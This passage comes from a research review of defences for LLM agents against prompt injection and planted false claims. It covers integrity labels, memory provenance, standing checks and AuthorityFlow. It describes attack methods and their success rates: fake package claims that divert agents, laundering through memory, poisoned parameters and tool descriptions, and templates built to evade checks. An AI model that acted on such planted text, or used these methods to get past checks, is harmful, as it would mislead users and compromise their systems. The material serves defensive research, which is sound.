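Hiding text recovered much of the performance lost under the rules, except on travel tasks, where the rules already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o used the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over a basic agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

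The perfect security score shows only how well the rules work when every field is labelled correctly, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also recorded three successful attacks on the full system, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. One of their reasons was that an attack had altered text without changing the agent's actions. That is sensible in a study of prompt injection, but someone planting a false claim is trying to alter the text.

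FIDES's design also allows a policy to make an exception for very short answers, letting the planning model act on a quarantined model's answer if it is only a yes or no, since an instruction can't fit into one bit. The benchmark tests left this feature out. The exception should work well against prompt injection, but a premise attack may need only one bit, such as a false "no" when the question is whether a timeout setting still works.

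Completion rates alone can overstate the drawbacks of labels, because many real agents have to ask a person before every consequential action, and labels can reduce how often they ask. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted these approvals on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, because the agent could act without asking when its context contained no untrusted text, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. Prudentia, the system the paper introduces, also tells the planning model about the labels and rules. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent.

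### How fine a label should be

A system that tracks labels perfectly will still fail if the first label is wrong. The simplest choice is to label text by website, as browsers do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built the kind of policy that jeybird248 had called for. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything an agent reads with the origin it came from and applies the same label to any text the agent derives from it. Before the agent writes text to a site with a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user.

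SOPGuard is meant to stop leaks, such as an agent reading someone's bank details and then posting them on a forum because a comment there told it to. Most of the tests used imitation websites. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to imitation Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the type of data, and to Google Forms in at least 81%. SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero and made tasks take 2–6% longer.

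An origin label is much less useful for deciding what to believe. The library's manual and the comment below it have the same origin. If the agent is set to trust that origin for installation advice, it will treat a package suggested in the comment as the library maker's recommendation. If it isn't, it can't follow the manual either. Origin labels can also separate text that belongs together, since example.com and www.example.com count as different origins even when one company runs both.

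| Label attached to | Effect on the database manual | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Every page gets the maker's label | Comments count as the maker's words |
| Page | Pages with comments get a lower label | The manual text on those pages sinks too |
| Page element | The manual text and the comments get separate labels | One element can mix several writers, as a wiki paragraph does |
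| Field | Each comment's user name, date and text get separate labels | Somebody has to know who controls each field |

Kolluri and colleagues tested labels on page elements, using imitation Reddit and GitLab sites. They marked users' posts as untrusted, and buttons and other parts supplied by the site as trusted. Planted text diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. The tasks only involved upvoting a post or adding a comment, which the agent could do without reading what other users had written. A coding agent that opens a comment thread to find out why a setting fails, though, has to read the comments.

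Labels on fields can be more precise. Costa and colleagues note, for example, that mail servers can authenticate an email's sender address, but the sender can write anything in the body. But it's easy to misjudge a field. In one of their banking tasks, the agent had to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. It changed the password after seeing a large amount, without opening the untrusted description. The rules allowed this because amounts counted as trusted, even though a stranger making a payment would choose the amount.

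A richer label could list everyone who may have written the data, and combining two pieces of data would also combine their lists. If a maintainer merged a contributor's correction, its label would list both people, while the label for a paragraph on an open wiki would have to list everybody. Costa and colleagues describe such labels but tested only two-level labels. For an agent to use them, websites would have to publish authorship in a form that survives conversion to plain text.

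### Labels in stored memory

An agent's notes can outlast the task that produced them, so the labels have to last too. Suppose an agent reads the comment about the replacement package on Monday and saves a summary to memory: "The timeout setting is broken; use the other package." When the agent retrieves this summary during another task on Friday, the note looks like the agent's own conclusion because the agent wrote it.

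Ouyang and Hou (2026) call this laundering in *Memlineage*. Digital signatures don't prevent it, because the agent itself wrote and signed the note. Their system, MemLineage, signs each entry, adds it to a tamper-evident log like those used for website certificates, and records which earlier entries it came from. Each link to an earlier entry has a weight that estimates how much that entry influenced the new one. If every link in a chain back to an outside source has a weight above a chosen threshold, the new entry counts as untrusted. The agent can still recall it but can't use it to justify a sensitive action.

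In the researchers' tests, an agent without a defence failed against all three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so they show that the mechanism works when the weights are right. In a smaller test with a live model that the researchers deliberately made vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none with it.

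The weights are the weak point, because influence becomes harder to detect each time a model rewrites a text. Ouyang and Hou model this with a first link of weight 0.9 and a 30% reduction at each later step:

weight of the Kth link = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 would catch four rounds of rewriting, but the fifth would turn a stranger's claim into a trusted memory. The researchers recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five links. A lower threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted, which brings back the problem of sinking labels.

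In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works relevant to tracing what agents do and found that few reported keeping records that would reveal tampering. They also distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, so a record of influence alone doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason to act.

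### Claims passed from agent to agent

Agents that work in teams also pass claims along, often as plain text. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (November 2026) measured what happens to these claims along the way. They took claims that a fact-checking dataset lists as neither supported nor contradicted by the available evidence. Five agents in a row each wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything. In one version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it also received a structured record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history.

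| After five steps | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout: meaning unchanged | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Same model throughout: share of the output that is unsupported additions | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models: meaning unchanged | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Five different models: share of the output that is unsupported additions | 59.0% | 2.9% |

With five different models and no record, 21% of the final summaries contradicted the original claim. The models were small open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. The study also didn't test the parts of the record separately. Some of the benefit may have come from the structured format, which could encourage a model to copy a claim instead of rewriting it.

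The agents didn't always keep the record intact. In the mixed team, four of the five models preserved it in more than 99% of cases, but Mistral, the fourth model in the sequence, did so in only 64.6%. So at most 64.6% of the mixed runs kept a complete record at every step. Software could avoid this loss by storing the record outside the models' text, as FIDES does with its labels.

Cao and Dou's system preserves a claim's meaning, but they point out that it neither verifies claims nor blocks them. A planted recommendation would reach the fifth agent more intact with the record than without it. The fifth agent would also learn from the record that nothing supports the recommendation, but it would still have to use that information.

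### When the right source contains the wrong text

Some defences check whether a value came from the expected source. Wang, Li and Tian's system, AuthGraph, compares two graphs. The first records what the agent did and where its information came from. The second sets out which tools the task should need and which tool should supply each important value. A model builds this second graph using only the user's request and the list of available tools, so text on a web page can't influence it.

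In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has planted a fake flight code in a hotel listing. AuthGraph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The fake code doesn't appear in those results, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded.

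Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge that the check fails if an attacker poisons the flight search itself, because the fake code then comes from the expected tool. They call this "same-observation pollution" and exclude it from the attacks they try to stop.

Tampering with an airline search engine would be difficult, but the same attack on a source that outsiders can write to may require only posting a comment. Suppose AuthGraph requires the name of a database package to come from the tool that fetches the maker's manual. That tool returns the manual and the comment together, so a package name in the comment would pass the check. Labeling the two separately would close this gap, but it wouldn't help if the company's own outdated page named a package that a stranger has since registered. Labels track where a value came from, and deciding which source to trust for which fact is a separate task.

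### Who may raise a label

If labels could only go down, agents would eventually be unable to do much, so practical systems need a way to raise them. David Clark and David Wilson described one for business computing in 1987. In their model, outside data can enter the trusted records only through a certified procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it. The person who certifies a procedure isn't allowed to run it.

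A text should never be able to raise its own label. AGATE applies a similar principle to permissions, which it accepts only from the operator's settings or from an approval recorded by the software that runs the agent. Each approval covers one exact set of parameters, expires, and works a limited number of times. A comment claiming that the maintainer has approved a package therefore has no effect.

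Prudentia can ask the user to raise the label on a piece of untrusted text by endorsing it before the planning model reads it. If the user does, Prudentia treats the text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time and may reduce the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, but one careless endorsement allows all ten actions. The researchers assumed in their tests that people always judge correctly, and they left the design of the approval screen to future work.

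Costa and colleagues say a system might raise a document's label after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, though they warn against relying too heavily on such tools. In the same-origin study, Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on pages with planted instructions and on clean pages from real websites, and none had low rates of both misses and false alarms. One missed between 41% and 64% of the pages with planted instructions, depending on the site. Another missed at most 2% but flagged between 26% and 47% of clean pages. Even a perfect prompt-injection detector would pass a false claim that contained no instruction.

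Better evidence comes from someone who has checked the claim itself. A maintainer who merges a correction has at least read it, so the new text can reasonably get a label close to the manual's. Several websites repeating a claim are much weaker evidence, since they may all have copied it from the same wiki edit.

The agent can also test the timeout setting itself. If the setting fails the test, that would justify a higher integrity label for the claim that it is broken, but not for the advice to install a particular replacement. If the programmer then looks into the replacement and decides to use it, the approval can cover only that package and version, while the rest of the thread stays untrusted.

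## Which source is entitled to settle which fact

Trust in a source should cover only the facts that source may settle. The maker of the database library, for example, is a better authority on the library's timeout setting than on a competitor's product. Jøsang's "scope" expresses a similar idea for chains of people. An integrity label, by contrast, gives a text one rank, whatever the text is about.

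The right source can differ between two parts of one action. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. An outdated address in the agent's memory doesn't affect whether it should send an email, but it conflicts with the company directory on where to send it.

Liao and colleagues gave open models 450 tasks of this kind and changed only a line saying whether a piece of evidence came from a trusted source. Changing that line altered 5.4% of the models' choices when the evidence contradicted the right answer, compared with 1.7% when the evidence supported it. When untrusted evidence contradicted the right answer, a written policy on which sources had authority cut errors from 14.9% to 9.5%. Models respond to stated authority, but too weakly for a developer to rely on it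 alone.

### From "A says s" to "s"

In the early 1990s, logicians worked out a notation for this to determine whose requests a computer should obey. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who made a statement, from access control, which determines whether to trust that party on that statement. A website's certificate helps only with authentication.

In the logic of Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, "A says s" records that party A made statement s, which can be a command or a claim. Nothing follows about s itself without a further rule:

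A controls s = (if A says s, then s)

Each rule of this kind covers one statement. In an example from Abadi, B has authority over deleting file 1 and lets A speak for B. If A then says that files 1 and 2 can be deleted, the computer concludes only that it may delete file 1.

If A "speaks for" B, then B is responsible for everything A says. *Declarative Reconfigurable Trust Management* (2009) describes this as B delegating all of its authority to A, and notes that in practice it is useful to limit the delegation to one kind of statement.

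Gurevich and Neeman, in *DKAL*, show how someone can properly get from a claim to a fact:

1. An online shop called Chux tells Alice that she may download an article. Alice now knows that Chux said so, but not that it is true.
2. Best Publishing House owns the copyright, so Alice trusts Best on whether she may download the article. Best has not told her that she may.
3. Alice asks Best, which replies that it trusts Chux on this question.
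4. Alice's trust in Best includes a right to delegate, so she now trusts Chux on this question too. Chux has already answered it, so she knows that she may download the article.

If Alice had trusted Best without letting it delegate, the last step would fail. This is close to Jøsang's distinction between functional and referral trust, in a form that software can check.

Other rules name an authority for a whole class of facts. *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, by Becker, Fournet and Gordon, describes a language in which a computing cluster can rely on one security server to determine who is a researcher. A file server can also accept anyone's own declaration that they are a user.

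All these systems start with statements that software has already split into a speaker and a claim. But a package description is prose, which an agent tends to read as facts about the world.

### One false sentence about a rival

Louck and colleagues measured how much damage this can do. In each of their 72 test cases, an agent chose between two competing packages. The cases came from 24 pairs of packages across four registries, with the evidence favouring the honest package by three different margins. In one case, the honest package, connreef, had a release fourteen months newer than its rival's and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The description of the rival, poolwarden, contained the claims that it was the maintained successor and that connreef had been "frozen upstream".

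Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. Without the false sentence, it never chose the attacker's package in a slightly larger set that included these cases. The table shows the results when the researchers added information about the source or changed the description.

| What the agent saw | Attack succeeded | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
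| The false sentence, with no defence | 72 of 72 | – |
| A valid signature on the package | 69 of 72 | Not reported |
| The description, labelled as its publisher's own statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| The same label, and a warning that nobody checks claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| A note around the false sentence, saying it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| The description without the false sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

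The signature was genuine, because a real publisher had signed a real package. It was not evidence about connreef, but the model cited it in half of its replies as a reason to believe the claim.

Labelling the speaker failed because the model repeated the label without applying what it implied. In one reply, it attributed the claim that the rival had been retired to the attacker's documentation, then concluded from that claim that the attacker's package was the right choice. In Gurevich and Neeman's terms, the model knew only that a publisher had said something, but reasoned as though it knew the statement was true.

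The note around the sentence worked much better, but it could backfire because it was written in the registry's voice. One reply treated it as an official warning about the honest package. Removing the sentence avoids this problem and changed slightly fewer honest choices, 2.6% compared with 2.8% for the note. The 2.6% comes from a later, stricter reading of the replies. On the reading used for the note, removal changed 1.7%, so the gap is wider than the table suggests.

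Signed payments have the same weakness. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the parties to a purchase sign records of what the user wants, what is in the cart and how to pay. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted claims that a cheaper product was out of stock or discontinued and that a more expensive one had replaced it. The shopping agent switched to the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios, and every signature remained valid. The signatures show that nobody altered the purchase, but not that the agent had a good reason to make it. Because the signed records stay consistent, the researchers' defence in this case is to ask the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise.

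False claims work less well when the agent can see the deciding fact, but they can still succeed. In another shopping test, Louck and colleagues told an agent to choose by the displayed star rating, and claims disputing what the rating meant changed only 4 of 59 decisions. When they told Gemini to choose a package by its latest release date and whether the registry listed it as deprecated, however, the attack worked in 45 of 72 cases. Gemini sometimes quoted the correct dates and then followed the false claim.

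### Four questions a check can ask

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences in full and sorted them by the question each is designed to answer. They found three questions in all, and none of the answers distinguishes the attack from ordinary marketing.

| Question | The false claim about connreef | An honest description of poolwarden |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: did the text come from a permitted source? | Yes | Yes |
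| Influence: did the text affect the decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment: does the action serve the user's request? | Yes | Yes |
| Subject: may this speaker make claims about this subject? | No | Yes |

An origin check accepts the claim because it comes from the publisher's own registry entry, which the publisher is supposed to write. A stricter check could require the package name to come from the user, but a user who asks for "one dependency" hasn't named a package. CaMeL, which plans before it reads, refused all 348 legitimate tasks under its strict policy and stopped none of the attacks under two looser policies.

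Influence checks weaken a piece of evidence, have the agent decide again and compare the two decisions. But a package description is supposed to influence the choice of package. AttriGuard, the strongest defence of this kind in the comparison, stopped 7 of 131 attacks and changed 24 of 348 honest choices. Its developers had explicitly excluded cases in which a page legitimately determines what the agent does.

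Alignment checks look for instructions or actions that don't serve the user's goal. The false sentence contains no instructions, and the user asked for a connection library to be installed.

### Checking standing

The fourth question is about standing, which is whether a speaker's verified identity entitles it to make a claim about a given subject. Louck and colleagues' rule has two parts:

a claim is admissible if the speaker is its subject, or if the platform has named the speaker as an authority on that kind of claim

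The false sentence comes from poolwarden's publisher and makes a claim about whether anyone still maintains connreef. No registry lets one publisher settle that for another, so the claim is inadmissible. The software removes the sentence and asks the agent to choose again. It doesn't need to find out whether connreef is actually frozen, which would require information the registry doesn't hold.

The registry identifies who is speaking, but a language model has to infer from the text what the sentence is about, and it can get this wrong. Of 600 pairs of real entries, one model flagged six and another flagged four, but they agreed on only two, so the choice of model partly determines which honest publishers lose a sentence.

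The check flagged all 72 attack cases, as expected, because the researchers had built each one around a claim about a rival. On honest text, which is a more informative test, it flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%). One flag was for the package neo-async, whose text includes the claim that it "runs faster" than async. Two others came from confused names, such as mistaking part of "size-limit" for the package "limit".

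The researchers also told an attacking model how the check worked. The model wrote 30 sentence templates, and 27 got past the check every time. But the 29 templates tested further changed only 6 of 348 decisions, because the sentences that got past the check were too vague to persuade the agent. Attributing the claim to an unnamed third party kept most of its persuasive effect but never got past the check.

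A larger test ran the 72 cases on thirteen more models, but used only 24 cases each for the two most expensive. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%). It succeeded in none of the 24 cases for GPT-5.5, 10 of 24 for Claude Opus 5, and 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. After the researchers removed the offending sentences, 44 of the 426 successful attacks still worked (10.3% of those attacks, or about 5% of all decisions).

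Some of those 44 weren't due to the attacker's prose. One small model often misread which of two dates was later, and chose the attacker's package even when the package had no description. Even so, the attack survived on seven models, and the researchers had expected it to survive on at most one. The test reused sentences the researchers had already located, so it measured how well removal works on new models, not how well the check finds false claims.

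How much removing text hurts honest publishers depends on when the software does it. The table gives results for npm packages when gpt-oss-120b (an open OpenAI model) and Gemini make the choices.

| What the software removes | Honest choices changed, gpt-oss-120b | Honest choices changed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Every description | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| Any sentence that a second tool picks out as suspect | 0.9% | 2.6% |
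| The suspect sentence, only if the standing check also flags the entry | 0 of 348 | Not reported |

The last method stopped 130 of 131 attacks and removed text from only three of the 348 honest pairs. The middle method removed more from the publishers it affected, leaving them an average of 28% of their description in the first test and 42% in the second. It changed twelve choices, of which the researchers judged four worse, six neutral and two better.

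### Attacks that standing does not cover

The standing rule doesn't prevent publishers from lying about their own products. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack in which the attacker writes a description of their own tool that is designed to make an agent find and choose it. The attack succeeded 96.43% of the time against GPT-4o on one benchmark. The standing rule admits the entire description because the publisher is describing its own tool. If poolwarden's publisher wrote only that poolwarden was the fastest and best-maintained connection library available, the text would contain no rival's name for the check to match.

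An attacker can also plant decision rules instead of facts. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) tested this on tasks such as spam detection by adding false criteria while leaving the task unchanged. An attacker could similarly write in a package description that a good connection library should have few releases, because frequent releases are a sign of instability. That rule isn't about any package on the list, so the check has no package owner to look up.

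### AuthorityFlow

The standing rule works in a catalogue, where each entry has a publisher and each claim has a recognisable subject. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of matching sources to facts to agents' actions more generally. They study parameter poisoning, in which an agent takes the action its user wanted but uses a value supplied by an attacker. For example, it makes a requested bank transfer to an account number from a stranger's message, even though the payee's saved details haven't changed.

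Their defence, AuthorityFlow, works in four steps:

1. It splits what the agent has read into spans of uniform provenance and mutability, meaning that the same party wrote everything in a span and the same people can change it. In a bank record, the date that the bank fills in and the note that the payer types would be separate spans.
2. From the user's request, the tools' documentation and the spans, it works out which span may support which fact. It then freezes this relation before considering any proposed value, so later text can't change it. A span that calls itself official gains nothing by doing so.
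3. When the agent proposes an action, it traces each important value back through the facts needed to derive it, and finds the spans that support those facts.
4. It allows the action only if every fact passes two tests. The evidence must support the fact, and every span behind that evidence must have authority over it.

A source can pass one test and fail the other. In the paper's example, a review supports the location the agent has chosen but has no authority to determine it, so AuthorityFlow blocks the call. An official record can also have authority over a fact but contain no information about it.

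Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, a benchmark of 144 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Each task has a clean version and one with an attack. These are the results with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
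| AuthorityFlow, with a step that repairs blocked actions | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

CaMeL let through one attack and AuthorityFlow let through thirteen, but AuthorityFlow completed 56 more of the clean tasks. Which is better depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose that attackers target 1% of tasks and that failing a task loses only the value of completing it. CaMeL would then be the better choice only if the harm from a successful attack were more than about 460 times the value of a completed task. That makes CaMeL the better choice for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, but probably not for one that summarises messages.

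The benchmark also gives direct evidence for tying trust to particular facts. Replacing the task-specific relation with fixed trust in each source left attack success about the same (7.64%), but the agent completed only 59.72% of clean tasks. A fixed trust level low enough to stop a source from naming a payee also stops it from supplying harmless details. Dropping the test of a source's authority raised attack success to 62.50%, and dropping the test of whether the evidence supports the fact raised it to 28.47%.

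A language model makes most of these judgements, so their accuracy depends on the model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the checker, 24.31% of attacks succeeded. Freezing the relation also preserves any mistake in it. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the authoritative records, so they don't consider a publisher who lies in the registry entry that an agent is supposed to consult. AuthorityFlow could in principle let poolwarden's description settle what poolwarden does without letting it settle whether connreef is maintained, but the benchmark contains no such case.

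### Warnings from people who don't own the subject

The standing check removes claims from people with no formal connection to their subject, including some of the most valuable ones, such as a security researcher's warning that somebody else's package contains a dangerous flaw. Louck and colleagues call losing such warnings the risk that matters most in deployment. They suggest that registries name recognised security teams, and the bodies that issue official numbers for software flaws, as authorities on security warnings. The platform would control deprecation notices, and a project's owner would decide which package succeeds it.

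That works for established teams but not for newcomers. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in xz, discovered the backdoor that Jia Tan had added to it. A strict rule based on standing would have accepted Jia Tan's assurances about the software, because Jia Tan was a maintainer, and rejected Freund's warning.

Under the logic of "A says s", an agent can keep "a researcher says this package is dangerous" without concluding that it is, which is better than deleting the warning. The agent can then pause the installation and tell the programmer, but it should not install a different package because of the warning. Poolwarden's publisher gains a user only if the agent switches to Poolwarden, so pausing removes most of the reward for lying, though a rival could still use false warnings to cause delays. Abadi and colleagues also allow for joint authority, where two parties can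 together settle something that neither can settle alone. A registry could use this to withdraw a package when an outside researcher and one of its own staff both confirm a flaw.

The standing rule is harder to apply to reviews, because hardly any honest reviewer owns the hotel or restaurant under review. Applied literally, the rule would remove nearly every review and leave the hotel's own advertising. It helps to consider each fact separately. The booking site can settle whether the guest stayed there, and the guest is the best source on whether the room seemed noisy, but neither should supply the account number for the deposit. An agent can then use reviews to compare hotels but refuse to take payment details from them. Requiring a confirmed booking makes false reviews more expensive but doesn't rule them out, because someone who pays for a real stay can still lie about it.

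The rule can favour the wrong side in whistleblower cases. If an employee says that a company falsified its safety tests, the company has standing to deny the claim because it is the subject, but the employee has no standing. A platform can avoid this by giving authority over safety results to an independent inspector instead of the manufacturer. Until the inspector reports, an agent researching the company should tell its user about both the accusation and the denial, and say who made each. Deleting the accusation may be acceptable when an agent is choosing between two software packages, but here it would hide what the user most needs to know.

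Whistleblowers also often need to stay anonymous, but a standing check needs a verified identity. A newspaper can partly solve this by privately confirming the source's identity and publishing the claim under its own name. The agent must then decide whether it trusts the newspaper to check its sources, which is again referral trust.

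## How well models judge sources themselves

Several of the defences described so far use a language model's judgement. AuthorityFlow, for example, has a model work out which source may support which fact. A developer could go further by dropping the fixed labels and letting the agent's own model judge how much to trust each thing it reads.

### The case for the model's judgement

Integrity labels give the same rank to everything strangers write. One comment posted below the database manual might name the release in which the timeout setting broke and include a five-line test, while another only praises a different package. Both would get the lowest label, but a model that reads them can tell that the first is easy to check and the second resembles an advertisement.

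A model can also notice when a trusted source contains something out of place. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to mix ordinary policy with directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Labeling content by site would mark the whole page as trusted, because the wiki belongs to the company. OpenAI expects the model to recognize that an IT department wouldn't normally ask for this, and to check with the user before changing anything.

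Models also have some information about sources' reputations. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced people's ratings of source reliability moderately well. A capable model can also often recognise that a suggestion to put glue on pizza is a joke, which a record of who wrote it would not show.

Fixed rules also limit what an agent can do. CaMeL, which doesn't let outside text change its plan, completed none of the open-ended tasks in one test. A model that judged sources well could read everything, discount what was unreliable and still finish the task.

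### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) groups tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It should treat any instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands. The same applies to whatever a helper agent sends back to the agent directing it.

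OpenAI's October 2025 text gives tool outputs and quoted text "no authority by default", and ranks the model's own earlier messages equally low. It also recognizes that users can delegate authority without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious harm. In other cases, it should make its best guess and say so prominently. A file of agent instructions in the project's folder deserves more trust than a file in the downloads folder, and "a random web page should not be trusted at all".

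OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about instructions, but OpenAI spells out more of the procedure, while Anthropic leaves more to Claude's discretion. OpenAI also urges developers to put outside text in specially marked blocks, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone.

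Neither document gives much help with a false claim that contains no instruction. OpenAI's rule is about who may give instructions, and applying its complete distrust of random web pages to facts would make web search pointless. Anthropic's advice covers what to believe, but it sorts material by the quality of the website, and a planted comment can appear on a high-quality site. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so experiments are needed to show what models actually do.

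### A stable ranking that repetition overturns

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether 13 open-weight models take account of where information comes from. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, products and other entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values.

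The researchers first showed each pair without sources, then attributed the tables to different kinds of source, all equally fictional: a government office, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The measure is how far the attribution moved the model's answer:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Every model favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either people or social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

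This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for the subject. Schuster and colleagues don't think a perfect ranking exists for all contexts, and they point to a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The ranking also broke down easily. The researchers paired a claim from one government source with a conflicting claim from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

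| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models favored social media over the government. It made little difference whether the repetition came from a second person or the same one. But when two people agreed and the table appeared only once, the models still favored the government. Repeated text influenced them far more than the number of people behind it. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

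Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. So Schuster and colleagues tried retraining one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of the model to answer a prompt with a repeated table the same way a frozen copy answered it without the repetition. They combined this training with an instruction to consider the sources.

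Before training, repeating an unattributed claim shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points against a government source. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government source when nothing was repeated fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of its original size. Between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

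The training also carried over to kinds of source that the model hadn't seen. But a model trained to disregard repeated text might give too little weight to two people who reached the same conclusion separately. The tests used tidy tables and had the models answer without reasoning step by step, so they are a poor guide to how a current agent would handle a long forum thread.

### When only the source's authority changes

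Liao and colleagues audited actions instead of answers, changing only whether a statement was marked as trusted. In one task, the right action was to exchange a customer's items, but the added statement said to cancel the order.

Marking the statement as untrusted made a difference in 5.4% of competing cases, mostly for the better. It turned a wrong action into a right one in 4.0% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 1.2%.

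The rest of the context already pointed to the right action, and the models chose the wrong one only 6.7% of the time before the researchers added anything. Even a model that paid close attention to sources would therefore often have had no reason to change its action, so the 5.4% figure doesn't prove that models hardly notice sources.

A low figure also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model would score zero whether it ignored the mark completely or correctly rejected the statement both times. The models' internal scores are more informative. A competing statement from a trusted source lowered support for the right action by 2.08 on a logarithmic scale, and the same kind of statement from an untrusted source lowered it by 1.10. The untrusted statement therefore still had about half the effect, even though the prompt included a policy saying that such sources had no authority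 over the decision.

That remaining influence matters most when better evidence is missing. In a task about airline baggage, the user had authorised two bags, but an old stored preference said four. The model Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern (right, then wrong, then right again) appeared in 2.4% of such comparisons. An agent can easily lose its best evidence in ordinary use, for example when a directory lookup fails.

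The written policy on authority helped some models much more than others. When an untrusted statement competed with the right action, Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7% with the policy, while DeepSeek's stayed at around 28%. The policy also reduced errors when the competing statement was marked as trusted, and the models remained about as sensitive to the mark as before. It seems to have made them more careful in general without making them much better at telling sources apart.

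Greater sensitivity to source labels isn't always an improvement, either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight tested models changed 45–88% of their originally correct trivia answers when given a note that "the verified source" gave a certain wrong answer. The effect was stronger when the source sounded more authoritative. Anyone can type "verified source" into a comment, so a model should respond strongly to such a label only if it comes from software that outsiders can't write to.

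### Rating a source and acting on it

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models to compare sources directly, in 15 pairings. In 139 of the 195 resulting comparisons, the model stated the same preference that its behaviour showed, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference.

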